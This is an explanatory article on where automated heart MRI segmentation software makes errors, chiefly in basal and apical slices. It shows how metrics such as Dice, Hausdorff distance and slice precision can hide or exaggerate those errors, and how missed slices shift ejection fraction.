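# Where errors concentrate in automated medical image segmentation, and how that guides clinician review

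## From a scan to a clinical measurement

Medical image segmentation means labelling whether each pixel of a scan belongs to a given structure, such as an organ, a chamber inside an organ or a tumour. The resulting outline around the structure is also called a segmentation. Clinicians need these outlines because many measurements depend on a boundary. For example, measuring the volume of a heart chamber requires first deciding where the chamber ends.

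Doctors and technicians once drew all these outlines by hand, but software now draws many of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Teodoru, Tonch-Cerbu and colleagues, 2026) ranks segmentation and volume measurement as the most mature use of artificial intelligence in heart MRI, with programs that process a complete examination in seconds. The programs still make more mistakes in some parts of an organ than in others, so a clinician who has to approve the result has reason to check those parts first. The heart is the main example here because it has the most detailed evidence on where the mistakes occur.

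### The short-axis stack

A heart MRI includes cine images, which are short films of the beating heart. For volume measurements, the scanner films a series of parallel slices, called the short-axis stack, at right angles to the line from the heart valves to the tip of the heart. In most slices, the left ventricle, which pumps blood to the body, appears as a round pool of blood inside a thick ring of muscle, the myocardium. The right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs, appears as a thin-walled crescent against one side of that ring.

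Kramer, Barkhausen and colleagues (2020), in *Standardized cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging (CMR) protocols*, recommend slices 6 to 8 mm thick from the base of the left ventricle through its tip. With gaps of 2 to 4 mm between slices, there is one slice every 10 mm. Their example stack has nine slices, and stacks of ten to thirteen are common.

Basal slices lie near the valves, midventricular slices in the middle of the ventricles, and apical slices near the tip. The heart muscle forms a closed ring in midventricular slices. In basal slices, the valves and outflow tract interrupt the ring. In apical slices, the wall slants through the slice, so its edge looks blurred.

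Studies define these positions differently. *Multilevel comparison of deep learning models for function quantification* (Ammann, Hadler and colleagues, 2023) counted as basal only the topmost slice that the expert had outlined, plus any slice above it that the software had outlined by mistake. It applied the same rule at the apical end. *Improved AI-based Segmentation of Apical and Basal Slices from Clinical Cine CMR* (Mariscal-Harana, Kifle and colleagues, 2021) classed 20% of the outlined slices as basal, 60% as middle and 20% as apical. For a heart with ten outlined slices, the first study would count one slice as basal (if the software adds none) and the second would count two.

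Each slice is a film of some 25 to 50 frames, but the standard measurements use only end-diastole, when the ventricle is fullest, and end-systole, when it is emptiest. Under the consensus standard, *Standardized image interpretation and post-processing in cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Schulz-Menger, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), the reader goes through the whole stack and picks one frame for each moment, the same frame in every slice. On those frames the reader draws the inner border of the left ventricular muscle (the endocardial outline), its outer border (the epicardial outline) and the inner border of the right ventricle.

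As the heart contracts, its valves move towards its tip while the slices stay fixed. A basal slice that cuts through the ventricle at end-diastole may therefore cut through only the atrium, the chamber behind the valve, at end-systole.

### How outlines become numbers

The calculation treats the ventricle as a pile of discs. Each disc has the area inside one outline and a height equal to the slice spacing, which is the slice thickness plus any gap:

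> Volume = (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) × (slice thickness + gap)

Applied to the endocardial outlines at the two moments, the sum gives the end-diastolic volume (EDV) and the end-systolic volume (ESV). Two further measurements follow from them:

> Stroke volume = EDV − ESV
>
> Ejection fraction = stroke volume ÷ EDV

The mass of the left ventricle comes from the volume of its muscle, which is the volume inside the epicardial outlines minus the volume inside the endocardial ones. Muscle weighs 1.05 grams per millilitre:

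> Mass = (epicardial volume − endocardial volume) × 1.05 g/ml

At a slice spacing of 10 mm, each square centimetre of outlined area adds one millilitre to the volume. The areas below are invented, but their proportions are plausible for a healthy left ventricle.

| Slice | Area at end-diastole (cm²) | Area at end-systole (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | 18 | 0 (atrium only) |
| 2 | 21 | 11 |
| 3 | 22 | 11 |
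| 4 | 21 | 10 |
| 5 | 19 | 9 |
| 6 | 17 | 8 |
| 7 | 14 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 (apex) | 2 | 0 |
| Volume | 150 ml | 60 ml |

The stroke volume is 90 ml and the ejection fraction is 60%. If the software mistakes the atrium for the ventricle in slice 1 at end-systole and draws an outline of 14 cm² there, this one error raises the end-systolic volume to 74 ml, which lowers the stroke volume to 76 ml and the ejection fraction to 51%. If the software instead misses the apical slice at end-diastole, the ejection fraction falls only to 59%.

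If every outlined area is 5% too large at both end-diastole and end-systole, both volumes are also 5% too large and the errors cancel in the ejection fraction. Muscle mass can be more sensitive to outline errors because it is calculated from the difference between two larger volumes. If the epicardial volume in this heart is 250 ml, the muscle fills 100 ml and weighs 105 g. If only the epicardial areas are 5% too large, they add 12.5 ml to the muscle volume and make the mass 12.5% too high.

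The same disc sum gives the volumes of the right ventricle, though clinicians do not usually calculate its mass. In a patient without a leaking valve or an abnormal connection between the two sides of the heart, both ventricles should pump nearly the same amount per beat. Schulz-Menger and colleagues recommend using the left stroke volume, which is more reliable, to validate the right. A reader who found a mismatch would know that something is wrong but not which outline to fix.

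Treatment can depend on these numbers. In valve disease, for instance, they help clinicians decide when to intervene, according to *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance in the evaluation of heart valve disease*.

### How a network learns to draw the outlines

Most current segmentation software is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit example scans with outlines drawn by an expert. An outline used as the standard for training or scoring is called a reference segmentation, and it can be wrong.

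Ammann and colleagues describe a typical case, in which a trained physician outlined both ventricles in the scans of 148 patients at one Berlin institution. The researchers used 1,955 images from 119 of these patients for training and held back the other 29 patients for testing. They turned each set of outlines into a label map with one layer each for the left ventricular blood, the right ventricular blood and the left ventricular muscle.

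One of the trained networks was a U-Net, the standard design in this field. It takes in a single image of 256 by 256 pixels and shrinks it in stages, so that each stage summarises a wider patch of the picture, then enlarges the summary back to full size. Direct links between the shrinking and enlarging stages carry over fine detail lost in the summary. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each of the three layers at every pixel.

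A loss function compares this output with the expert's label map. In this study it combined a penalty for each wrongly labelled pixel with a penalty for poor overall overlap. After every batch of eight images, the training program adjusted the weights to lower the loss. It went through the training images up to 700 times and stopped early if the overlap no longer improved. The researchers also used data augmentation, altering the images at random by zooming, blurring, adding noise or changing the contrast, so that the network would not depend on one particular image appearance. After training, a final step kept only the largest connected region for each structure and converted it into an outline.

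Two features of this procedure affect where errors arise. First, the network received one slice at a time, so it could not use neighbouring slices to determine whether a pool of blood was in the ventricle or the atrium. (Some other networks process the stack as a three-dimensional block.) Second, training rewards agreement with the reference, whatever convention the reference follows. For example, Schulz-Menger and colleagues would ideally count the papillary muscles, small columns of muscle inside the ventricle, as muscle, but they accept the common practice of counting them as blood. The Berlin outlines include them as blood, so a network trained on those outlines learns to do the same.

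### Distribution shift and external tests

Training fits a network's weights to one collection of scans. It does not directly constrain how the network behaves on scans that look different, and an ordinary segmentation network still labels every pixel in those scans. Distribution shift is a difference between the scans a network was trained on and the scans it is used on.

The scanner is the most obvious source of variation between images. Brightness, contrast and sharpness differ between manufacturers, and between models from the same manufacturer. Magnet strength also matters. Kramer and colleagues note that dark bands and flow artefacts affect the usual cine sequence more at 3 tesla than at 1.5 tesla.

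A change of protocol can have a similar effect within a single study. *Longitudinal trajectories of left ventricular myocardial remodeling* reports that the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis first scanned its participants using a gradient-echo sequence with 6 mm slices, and at follow-up used a steady-state sequence with 8 mm slices and 2 mm gaps. Gradient-echo sequences give a larger left ventricular mass and smaller volumes than steady-state sequences, according to the *Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance (SCMR) expert consensus for CMR imaging endpoints*. Some of the measured change between two such scans would therefore appear even if every outline were perfect.

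Hospitals differ in their patients and in their rules for drawing outlines. A poor score at a new hospital is therefore hard to interpret, because the network may have drawn a defensible outline that follows another convention. Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* against earlier tests that combined public image collections outlined using different procedures.

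Disease changes the shape of the heart. The organisers of the M&Ms-2 challenge, a 2021 competition on segmenting the right ventricle, excluded dilated right ventricle and tricuspid regurgitation (a leak in the valve between the right atrium and ventricle) from the training scans. *Transforming Heart Chamber Imaging* (2024) reports that the purpose was to test networks on diseases absent from their training data. Healthy anatomy can also differ from the training data, as when a network trained only on middle-aged adults is used on a child's heart.

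These shifts occur together. A new hospital may have a different scanner, a different protocol and sicker patients, so if accuracy drops there, one can't tell from the drop alone which of them caused it. Data augmentation helps with the variations the developers thought to simulate.

The origin of the test scans therefore matters as much as their number. The 29 test patients in the Berlin study came from the same clinical collection as the training patients, so their results show how well the network does on scans like those it was trained on. An external test set consists of scans from a source that supplied no training data. Mariscal-Harana and colleagues trained on scans from two British hospitals, then tested on 456 other scans from those hospitals and on two public collections from elsewhere.

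Three public collections recur in this research:

- **ACDC**, the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge, holds scans of 150 patients from one hospital in Dijon, in five equal groups (four kinds of heart disease and one of healthy people), all from two Siemens scanners, according to CREATIS, the Lyon laboratory that hosts the data.
- **M&Ms**, the Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease challenge, brought together 375 scans from six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada, on scanners from Siemens, Philips, General Electric and Canon, with one set of outlining rules for all.
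- **UK Biobank** is a health study of volunteers who were 40 to 69 years old when they joined, and its imaging centres all use the same equipment and protocol, as Petersen, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *UK Biobank's cardiovascular magnetic resonance protocol*, describe.

UK Biobank is by far the largest of these datasets, and it reported scanning its 100,000th volunteer in July 2025. Experts have manually outlined the heart in only a fraction of those scans, 5,065 according to *Prospective association between handgrip strength and cardiac structure and function*. UK Biobank's uniformity suits population research but makes it a weak test of distribution shift. M&Ms is more varied. ACDC includes many patients with disease, but all its scans come from one hospital. Mariscal-Harana and colleagues also found that its image stacks don't cover the full base of the heart, which seriously limits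 its use for studying errors there.

Case counts for the same dataset vary between papers. Many papers use only the 100 ACDC patients outside the official test group of 50, and *Deformable Image Registration for Self-supervised Cardiac Phase Detection* (2025) uses a version of M&Ms with 345 scans from five hospitals.

### The reader's problem

Ten slices at two moments make twenty images. Most have three outlines, two for the left ventricle and one for the right, so a single automated result may contain more than fifty outlines. Ammann and colleagues put the time for drawing them by hand at up to 20 minutes per patient. Schulz-Menger and colleagues require the person reading the scan to check automatic outlines, so automation saves time only if checking is much quicker than drawing.

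Checks are sometimes skipped. Early UK Biobank releases, for example, included left ventricular volumes that the scanner's built-in software had calculated from outlines no one had reviewed. Petersen and colleagues advised researchers to check the quality themselves as their projects required.

A clinician with a few minutes to review a scan could give every image equal attention. In a ten-slice stack with one basal and one apical slice, four-fifths of that time would go to the middle of the heart. Whether the clinician should divide the time this way or check some outlines first depends on where the errors are and how much each one changes the volumes and the ejection fraction.

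## How the location of errors is measured

To find where segmentation software makes errors, researchers run it on scans that an expert has already outlined, score its outlines against the expert's, and group the scores by position in the organ. The choice of score and the method of grouping can each change where in the organ the software appears least accurate.

### Overlap, distance and volume

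The most common score is the Dice score, which measures how much two outlined areas overlap. If A is the area inside the software's outline and B the area inside the expert's,

> Dice(A, B) = 2 × |A ∩ B| ÷ (|A| + |B|)

where |A ∩ B| is the area that lies inside both. Identical outlines score 1, or 100%, and outlines with no area in common score 0. With volumes in place of areas, the same formula works for a whole organ.

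The Dice score depends on the size of a structure as well as on how well its border is drawn. Suppose the left ventricular blood pool is a disc of radius 25 mm, a realistic size for the middle of the heart at end-diastole, and the software's outline is 1 mm too small all the way round. The overlap is then the smaller disc, and π cancels:

> 2 × 24² ÷ (25² + 24²) = 1152 ÷ 1201 ≈ 0.96

Near the apex the pool might have a radius of only 6 mm. The same 1 mm error there gives

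> 2 × 5² ÷ (6² + 5²) = 50 ÷ 61 ≈ 0.82

With 7 mm between slices, the error removes 1.1 ml from the large disc and 0.24 ml from the small one, so the slice with the worse Dice score affects the volume less. Software that placed every border equally well would still get lower Dice scores towards the apex.

A 1 mm error is also narrower than a pixel in many scans. *A comparison of vendor artificial intelligence solutions for automated post-processing* (Hadler, Ammann and colleagues, 2026) tested three programs on 346 heart scans whose pixels averaged 1.79 mm across. At that size, the 6 mm disc covers about 35 pixels, so a single pixel is almost 3% of it. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue of scoring problems compiled by 62 experts, includes this sensitivity to single pixels among the pitfalls of Dice.

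Thin structures have the same problem. If the muscle around the 25 mm pool is 8 mm thick and the software draws it 1 mm too thin on each side, the score is only 0.86.

The expected Dice score varies widely between organs. According to *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems*, a score of 0.8 would be exceptionally good for the optic nerves and very poor for the brain or lungs. Agreement between human readers also depends on size. In *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma*, the average Dice score between two readers rose from 0.777 for tumours under 5 cm³ to 0.902 for those over 50 cm³.

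Outlines of quite different shapes can have the same Dice score, so many studies also report the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the borders are at their worst point. For every point a on the software's outline, one finds the distance d to the nearest point b on the expert's outline and keeps the largest of these distances. One then does the same starting from the expert's outline and takes the larger of the two results:

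> Hausdorff(A, B) = max { maxₐ min_b d(a, b), max_b minₐ d(a, b) }

Distances between the two outlines need to be measured in both directions. If the software's outline has a narrow bulge, every point on the expert's outline may still lie close to the software's, so the error shows up only in the distance from the tip of the bulge to the expert's outline.

The Hausdorff distance is 1 mm for both discs above, so it does not have the size problem. However, one point can determine the result. A stray pixel 15 mm outside the large disc would barely change the Dice score but would raise the Hausdorff distance to 15 mm. The stray pixel can just as well be in the reference segmentation. Many studies therefore use the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum, which Reinke and colleagues describe as a remedy for such outliers.

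Distances between borders can also miss a hole in the middle of a segmentation, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates. The hole does lower the Dice score, because it reduces the overlap. But Dice is 0 whenever two outlines don't overlap, whether they are 2 mm or 50 mm apart, so *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation* recommends distances for small structures. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing scores, advises adding a boundary measure to Dice when a structure is small and its reference is uncertain. For structures that are small relative to the pixels, it recommends considering instead whether the software found the structure at all.

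Neither score is in units that a cardiologist uses. Hadler, Wetzl and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction of Lazy Luna an automatic software-driven multilevel comparison*, added a third measure for that purpose, the difference in millilitres on each slice:

> Volume difference = (|A| − |B|) × slice spacing

Comparing volumes can miss errors of location. *An automatic multi-tissue human fetal brain segmentation benchmark* points out that two outlines can enclose equal volumes without overlapping at all. Ammann and colleagues saw a similar problem in some apical slices, where the network's outline had about the right area but was in the wrong place.

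Averaging signed differences can also hide errors, because outlines drawn too large offset those drawn too small. For one of the three programs in the 2026 comparison, the average signed difference in basal right ventricular area was only 0.1 cm², but the average absolute difference was 1.6 cm².

### Assigning slices to positions

Stacks have different numbers of slices, so researchers need a rule for which slices to compare across patients. One of the two rules introduced earlier divides the heart using a fixed 20/60/20 split of the outlined slices. The other, which Ammann and colleagues used, instead takes the expert's outermost slice at each end plus any spurious slices beyond it.

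Mariscal-Harana and colleagues, who used the fixed split, also drew continuous curves of the Dice score from base to apex by interpolating each stack's scores to 101 points. In a heart with eleven outlined slices, a measured score would fall on every tenth point, and straight lines would fill in the rest. The curves make short and long hearts comparable, but most of their points are not measurements. If one slice in the middle of that heart scored 0, the curve would dip across 20 points, or across 40 in a heart with six slices.

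To see how much the choice of rule affects the results, suppose a heart has ten outlined slices and the software scores 0.93 on every slice it outlines correctly.

| Software error | Basal Dice, fixed 20/60/20 split | Basal Dice, expert's top slice plus spurious slices |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the top slice | 0.47 (one slice at 0, one at 0.93) | 0 (one slice at 0) |
| Outlines an extra slice above the top one | 0.93 (extra slice not counted) | 0.47 (one slice at 0.93, one at 0) |

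The fixed split puts slices that the expert left empty in a separate "non-cardiac" group, so spurious outlines on them appear not to count toward the basal score. Under the other rule they count in full. Software that tends to draw too many basal slices would therefore score well under the fixed split and poorly under the other rule. The fixed split also groups the outermost slice with a neighbour that is usually easier, which dilutes the outermost slice's errors. Basal scores from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly, and the studies also used different scans and networks.

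Both rules treat the expert's choice of slices as correct, but experts don't all use the same criterion. The reference segmentations in the 2026 vendor comparison included a basal slice if muscle surrounded at least half of the blood pool, but Mullally, Goyal and colleagues (2013) found in *Marked variability in published CMR criteria for left ventricular basal slice selection* that published definitions vary.

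The basal Dice score can even depend on which of two readers serves as the reference. Suppose reader 1 outlines one more slice at the base than reader 2. If reader 1 is the reference, the basal group contains only that extra slice, which reader 2 missed. If reader 2 is the reference, the group contains the extra slice and one that both readers outlined. The images and outlines are the same, but the basal Dice score is 0 in the first case and about half the normal value in the second. *A semi-automated quality assurance tool for cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (Hadler, Grassow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Lazy Luna that lets the user define the base from either reader or from the four-chamber view, a lengthwise image of the heart that shows the valves between the atria and ventricles. Using the four-chamber view makes the base less dependent on either reader's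 slice choices, provided the patient did not move or breathe differently between the two sets of images.

### Wrong slices and badly drawn outlines

A slice decision error is an outline on a slice that the expert left empty, or an empty slice where the expert drew an outline. It is a different kind of mistake from a badly placed border, and it needs its own measures:

> Precision = slices that both outlined ÷ slices that the software outlined
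>
> Recall = slices that both outlined ÷ slices that the expert outlined

Spurious slices lower the precision and missed slices lower the recall. The shape of the outline has no influence on either.

Precision and recall have other meanings elsewhere in this literature. When applied to voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, they depend on the outline, and Dice is their harmonic mean, as *Fully Automated Thrombus Segmentation on CT Images* notes. Mariscal-Harana and colleagues report precision and recall of about 92% for a network that sorts slices into basal, middle, apical and non-cardiac, so these figures measure the sorting, not the outlines.

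Slice decision errors can dominate an average Dice score. For the U-Net in the Berlin study, the basal Dice score for the left ventricular blood pool was 67.1% over all basal slices and 92.6% over those that both the network and the expert had outlined. The published percentages make it possible to work out the counts. Both had outlined 50 slices, at an average of 92.6%, and only one of them had outlined another 19, which scored 0:

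> 50 × 92.6% ÷ 69 = 67.1%

The network's basal outlines were therefore good when it outlined the right slice, so checking whether a basal slice should have an outline at all is more useful than adjusting its border. A reader who saw only the 67.1% might conclude that the network draws poor borders at the base and spend time adjusting them.

The 19 disagreements include both missed and spurious slices, but the published labels for precision and recall appear to be swapped. Ammann and colleagues report a basal precision of 86.2% and a recall of 82.0%, which correspond to 50 of 58 and 50 of 61 slices. Their position rule gives each of the 29 test patients exactly one expert basal slice at each of the two moments, or 58 in total. Recall is the share of the expert's slices that the model found, so its denominator should be 58. If the labels are swapped, the U-Net missed 8 of the expert's basal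 slices and added 11 of its own.

The label swap would matter more at the apex. As printed, the figures for the left ventricular blood pool mean that the U-Net wrongly added outlines on 13 apical slices and missed them on 4. If the labels were swapped, it missed 13 and wrongly added 4, so a reviewer should mostly look for missing outlines. The vendor comparison supports a swap, since all three of its programs missed outlines on apical slices more often than they added them.

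Averages over a whole stack must also account for slices that both the expert and the software correctly left empty, where the Dice formula divides zero by zero. Hadler and colleagues' 2022 version of Lazy Luna scores such a slice as 100% because the decision to leave it empty was right. Their 2025 paper uses the same label, "all slices", for an average that excludes these slices and covers only those that at least one reader outlined.

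In a hypothetical stack of twelve slices, an expert outlined ten. The software misses the basal slice and scores 92% on the other nine.

| Slices in the average | Dice score |
|---|---|
| The 9 that both outlined | 92.0% |
| The 10 that at least one outlined | 82.8% |
| All 12, with each correctly empty slice at 100% | 85.7% |

If the scanner had recorded four more empty slices beyond the heart, the last figure would have risen to 89.3% with no change in the software's outlines. Empty slices can even raise the average for the full stack above the average for the slices that both outlined. For example, the U-Net's right ventricular outlines at end-systole scored 83.2% over all slices and 82.6% over the shared ones.

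Comparing two averages can show whether a low score comes from disagreement over which slices contain a structure or over where its edges are. In the 2025 study, a commercial program's outlines of basal muscle scored 20% over slices with an outline from either the program or the reference, and 88% over slices with outlines from both. If slices with only one outline score 0, fewer than a quarter of the slices in the first average had both. Almost all of the low score came from disagreement over which slices contain muscle.

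The Hausdorff distance compares two outlines, so missed and spurious slices, which have only one, are normally excluded from its average. In the vendor comparison, the program with the smallest basal Hausdorff distance for the left ventricular blood pool, 3.5 mm, also missed 40.5% of the basal slices and may have outlined only the easier ones.

Some studies pool all the pixels of a scan, or of a whole dataset, into one Dice score instead of averaging slices, so large structures dominate the score. In the ten-slice heart tabulated earlier, areas at end-diastole range from 18 cm² at the base to 2 cm² at the apex. If software misses either end slice and segments the other nine perfectly, the average per slice is 0.90. The pooled score is 0.94 for a missed base and 0.99 for a missed apex. *Decision Support System for Liver Lesion Segmentation* describes the same effect when software misses a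 small tumour in a scan that contains several large ones. Pooling comes closer to the effect on volume, but a missed apical slice barely lowers the score. Reinke and colleagues warn that one popular software library pools every pixel in the dataset by default.

### From a missed slice to the ejection fraction

Average Dice scores don't show how an error changes the patient's measurements. Finding that out requires including the slice's error in the disc sum used to calculate volume. For example, a left ventricle with the same volumes as before, 150 ml at end-diastole and 60 ml at end-systole, has an ejection fraction of 60%. In this example, the slices are 7 mm apart, as in the Berlin scans.

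If the software misses a basal slice of 12 cm² at end-diastole, the measured end-diastolic volume falls by 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 ml, to 141.6 ml. The stroke volume falls to 81.6 ml, which gives an ejection fraction of 57.6%. The table shows the effects of other errors on measurements of the same heart.

| Error | EDV (ml) | ESV (ml) | Stroke volume (ml) | Ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 60.0% |
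| Misses 12 cm² basal slice at end-diastole | 141.6 | 60.0 | 81.6 | 57.6% |
| Misses 8 cm² basal slice at end-systole | 150.0 | 54.4 | 95.6 | 63.7% |
| Misses both basal slices | 141.6 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 61.6% |
| Misses 2 cm² apical slice at end-diastole | 148.6 | 60.0 | 88.6 | 59.6% |
| Misses 12 cm² basal slice at end-diastole and outlines 8 cm² of atrium at end-systole | 141.6 | 65.6 | 76.0 | 53.7% |

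Every wrong slice in this table scores a Dice of 0. The missed apical slice changes the ejection fraction by 0.4 percentage points, and the missed basal slice at end-diastole changes it by 2.4. Missing both basal slices changes the ejection fraction less than missing either one alone, although it adds a second zero to the Dice average.

As in the earlier example, equal percentage errors in the two volumes would cancel when the ejection fraction is calculated. Here the end-diastolic volume is underestimated by 5.6% and the end-systolic volume by 9.3%, so the calculated ejection fraction is slightly too high. The errors would cancel if the missed end-systolic slice measured 4.8 cm², but both volumes would still be too small, which matters to a clinician who follows the size of the ventricle over time.

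The 5.6% error from the missed basal slice above is realistic. Lawton, Manghat and colleagues (2015), in *Positioning the first short axis slice for ventricular volume analysis*, estimate that volumes may be 5 to 10% out if the first slice lies partly in the atrium, although they were looking at how the technician positions the slices, not at outlining. Thicker slices increase the error, and with 10 mm spacing, missing the same 12 cm² would lower the ejection fraction to 56.5%.

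The last row of the table combines opposite mistakes at the two moments. Hadler and colleagues found this pattern in their 2025 test of a commercial program on 144 patients. They judged the program against tolerance ranges based on how much one expert's results varied when that expert outlined the same scans twice. The ranges were ±10.8 ml for the end-diastolic volume, ±7.3 ml for the end-systolic volume, ±4.5 ml for the stroke volume and ±5.3 percentage points for the ejection fraction. The program's average error was within the range for both left ventricular volumes but outside it for the stroke volume. When the researchers traced large stroke volume errors back to the images, they found that the program had made opposite decisions about the basal slice at the two moments.

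The invented heart shows the same pattern. In the last row, both volumes are within tolerance, one 8.4 ml too low and the other 5.6 ml too high. But the stroke volume is 14 ml too low and the ejection fraction 6.3 points too low, both well outside tolerance. Checking each volume separately would miss the problem, so a reviewer needs to look at the basal slices from end-diastole and end-systole together.

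### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| How well do the outlines fit? | Dice and Hausdorff distance on slices that both outlined | Missed and spurious slices |
| Are the right slices outlined? | Precision and recall per slice | Shape and size of the outlines |
| Where does one wrong slice change the volume most? | Absolute volume difference per slice | Outlines with the right area in the wrong place |
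| Where does most of the error lie in total? | Share of all wrong voxels at each position | Whether one slice or many caused it |
| Which part of the border goes wrong? | Map in a common anatomical frame | Slices or shapes peculiar to one patient |

The third and fourth questions are easy to confuse. In the Berlin study, the average absolute volume error across all three networks was 4.2 ml per basal slice and 0.9 ml per midventricular slice. But a heart with eight midventricular slices and one basal slice would have a total of 7.2 ml of error in the middle and 4.2 ml at the base. Mislabeled voxels can add up in the same way. An outline drawn 1 mm too far inward on each of eight slices of radius 25 mm mislabels slightly more tissue than missing one basal slice of 12 cm².

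For a clinician with little time, the volume difference per slice is the better guide to which slices to check first. The middle of that heart would need eight small adjustments, while the base would need one new outline. The share of wrong voxels is more useful to a developer, or to a clinician who suspects the software draws every border slightly too tight.

Position along the stack also doesn't show where on the outline an error occurs. Researchers can map this by fitting every patient's organ to a common shape and averaging the errors at each point, as studies of other organs do on surfaces and brain templates. For the left ventricle, Lazy Luna can divide the muscle into the American Heart Association's standard segments. Such a map depends on how well the patients' organs are aligned. In one scan from the 2025 study, two readers placed the reference point for the segments 12 mm apart,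 which changed the differences between their segment values.

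## Where experts disagree with one another

All of these scores treat an expert's outline as correct. But experts outline the same scan differently, most of all at the ends of the ventricles. If two cardiologists would disagree about a slice, the software may score low there only because its outline is closer to the one drawn by the cardiologist who didn't provide the reference.

### Why the base is ambiguous

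At the base, where the valves interrupt the ring of muscle, the reader must first decide whether the slice shows the ventricle. Schulz-Menger and colleagues count the outflow tract, the channel that leads to the aorta, as part of the ventricle up to the cusps of the aortic valve, so a correct outline may have to cross an area where no muscle marks the edge.

A pixel also shows the average brightness of everything within the thickness of the slice, which radiologists call the partial volume effect. If dark muscle fills half the thickness and bright blood fills the other half, the pixel is grey, and readers differ on whether to count it as wall. Blood looks much the same in the atrium and the ventricle, so the wall is often the only clue to which chamber the slice shows.

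Because the valves move, the decision to include a slice can change between end-diastole and end-systole. Schulz-Menger and colleagues describe two ways to decide and say that experts have not agreed on which to use. The first is to watch the film, because the wall of the ventricle thickens and its cavity shrinks as the heart contracts. The second is the 50% rule, which includes a slice if muscle surrounds at least half of the blood pool.

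The two methods can give different answers. If muscle surrounds 40% of the pool and visibly thickens, the first method includes the slice but the 50% rule excludes it. The 50% rule also counts either a slice's whole volume or none of it. With a pool of 12 cm² and slices 10 mm apart, a reader who thinks muscle surrounds 52% of the pool adds 12 ml to the volume, while one who thinks it surrounds 48% adds nothing.

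Where the top slice shows only a small crescent of muscle and no ventricular blood, Schulz-Menger and colleagues recommend drawing an epicardial outline but no endocardial one. The slice then counts towards muscle mass but not ventricular volume.

The right ventricle is even harder, partly because technicians line up the short-axis stack with the left ventricle. Fratz, Schuhbaeck and colleagues note in *Axial slices compared to short-axis slices* (2009) that its basal boundary is difficult to trace on short-axis slices. Axial slices, which run straight across the chest, are an alternative. Schulz-Menger and colleagues say that axial slices show the tricuspid valve best, while short-axis slices are better for the lower wall. Readers should include the right ventricle up to the pulmonary valve, which sits higher than the tricuspid valve, so a single basal slice can contain the right atrium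 on one side and the ventricle's outflow tract on the other.

### Why the apex is ambiguous

The slanting wall near the tip of the heart has a blurred edge, whose width depends on the slice thickness and on the angle between the wall and the direction in which the stack runs:

> Width of blur = slice thickness × tan(angle)

In an 8 mm slice, a wall tilted by 10° has a blurred edge 1.4 mm wide, which is less than one pixel if the pixels are 1.5 mm across. A wall tilted by 45° has a blurred edge 8 mm wide, or more than five pixels. In a cavity with a radius of only 6 mm, readers can place the border in quite different positions within that 8 mm edge.

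The inner surface of the ventricle also has ridges of muscle called trabeculae, which some readers trace around and others include in the blood pool. *Towards automatic classification of cardiovascular magnetic resonance Task Force Criteria*, a study of an inherited disease of the right ventricle, suggests heavy trabeculation and low contrast between tissues as reasons readers vary most in apical and basal slices. At end-systole the apical cavity may close completely, so readers can disagree about whether there is any blood to outline.

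### How much trained readers differ

In *Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, Suinesiaputra, Bluemke and colleagues (2015) compared how seven experts from seven specialist laboratories in six countries outlined the left ventricle in the same 15 scans. Each expert followed their laboratory's usual practice. The coordinating centre chose the end-diastolic and end-systolic frames in advance, but the experts chose which slices to outline.

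The researchers combined the seven sets of outlines into a consensus using the STAPLE method. It starts from a majority vote on each pixel. It then estimates how reliably each reader identifies pixels inside and outside the structure, and recalculates the consensus using those estimates to weight the readers. It alternates between these two steps until the result stops changing. A slice received a consensus outline only if at least four of the seven readers had outlined it.

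The readers disagreed most in apical slices and in the outflow tract, where contrast was low. But these slices contributed little to the average differences in volume between laboratories, which came mostly from readers who consistently drew slightly larger or smaller outlines throughout the ventricle. Individual readers' average end-diastolic volumes ranged from 36.6 ml below the consensus to 40.5 ml above it, and their average ejection fractions from 11.7 percentage points below to 12.8 above.

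A difference of 40 ml doesn't require any large error. If a heart has eight slices with a radius of 25 mm, spaced 10 mm apart, drawing each outline 3 mm too large adds

> 8 × π × (2.8² − 2.5²) cm² × 1 cm ≈ 40 ml

This finding is compatible with checking the ends first, because it concerns each reader's average difference from the consensus. A reader who wrongly includes a basal slice in one patient and wrongly omits one in the next may have no average bias, but these mistakes make the differences vary more from patient to patient. For end-diastolic volume, the standard deviation of the differences ranged from 5.0 to 11.6 ml across readers. One basal slice could account for a difference of that size, although the study does not break down the variation by position. A laboratory can correct a constant bias for all its patients at once, but someone has to find a wrong basal slice in the individual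 scan.

Gröschel, Hadler and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Quality in Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance*, directly counted readers' decisions about which slices to outline. Four experts agreed on reference outlines for ten routine scans, and 46 other readers then outlined the same scans from scratch. The 19 beginners had no experience of heart imaging, the 21 intermediates had used other methods such as ultrasound, and the six experts had extensive experience with heart MRI. The table shows how often readers in each group added or overlooked a basal slice.

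| Readers | Left ventricle, end-diastole | Left ventricle, end-systole | Right ventricle, end-diastole | Right ventricle, end-systole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 37.9% | 28.4% | 61.2% | 57.6% |
| Intermediates | 39.0% | 34.3% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Experts | 11.7% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |

The beginners' figures for the right ventricle are recalculated here using 170 readings. The published figures, 54.7% and 51.6%, use 190, which includes two beginners who did not outline the right ventricle.

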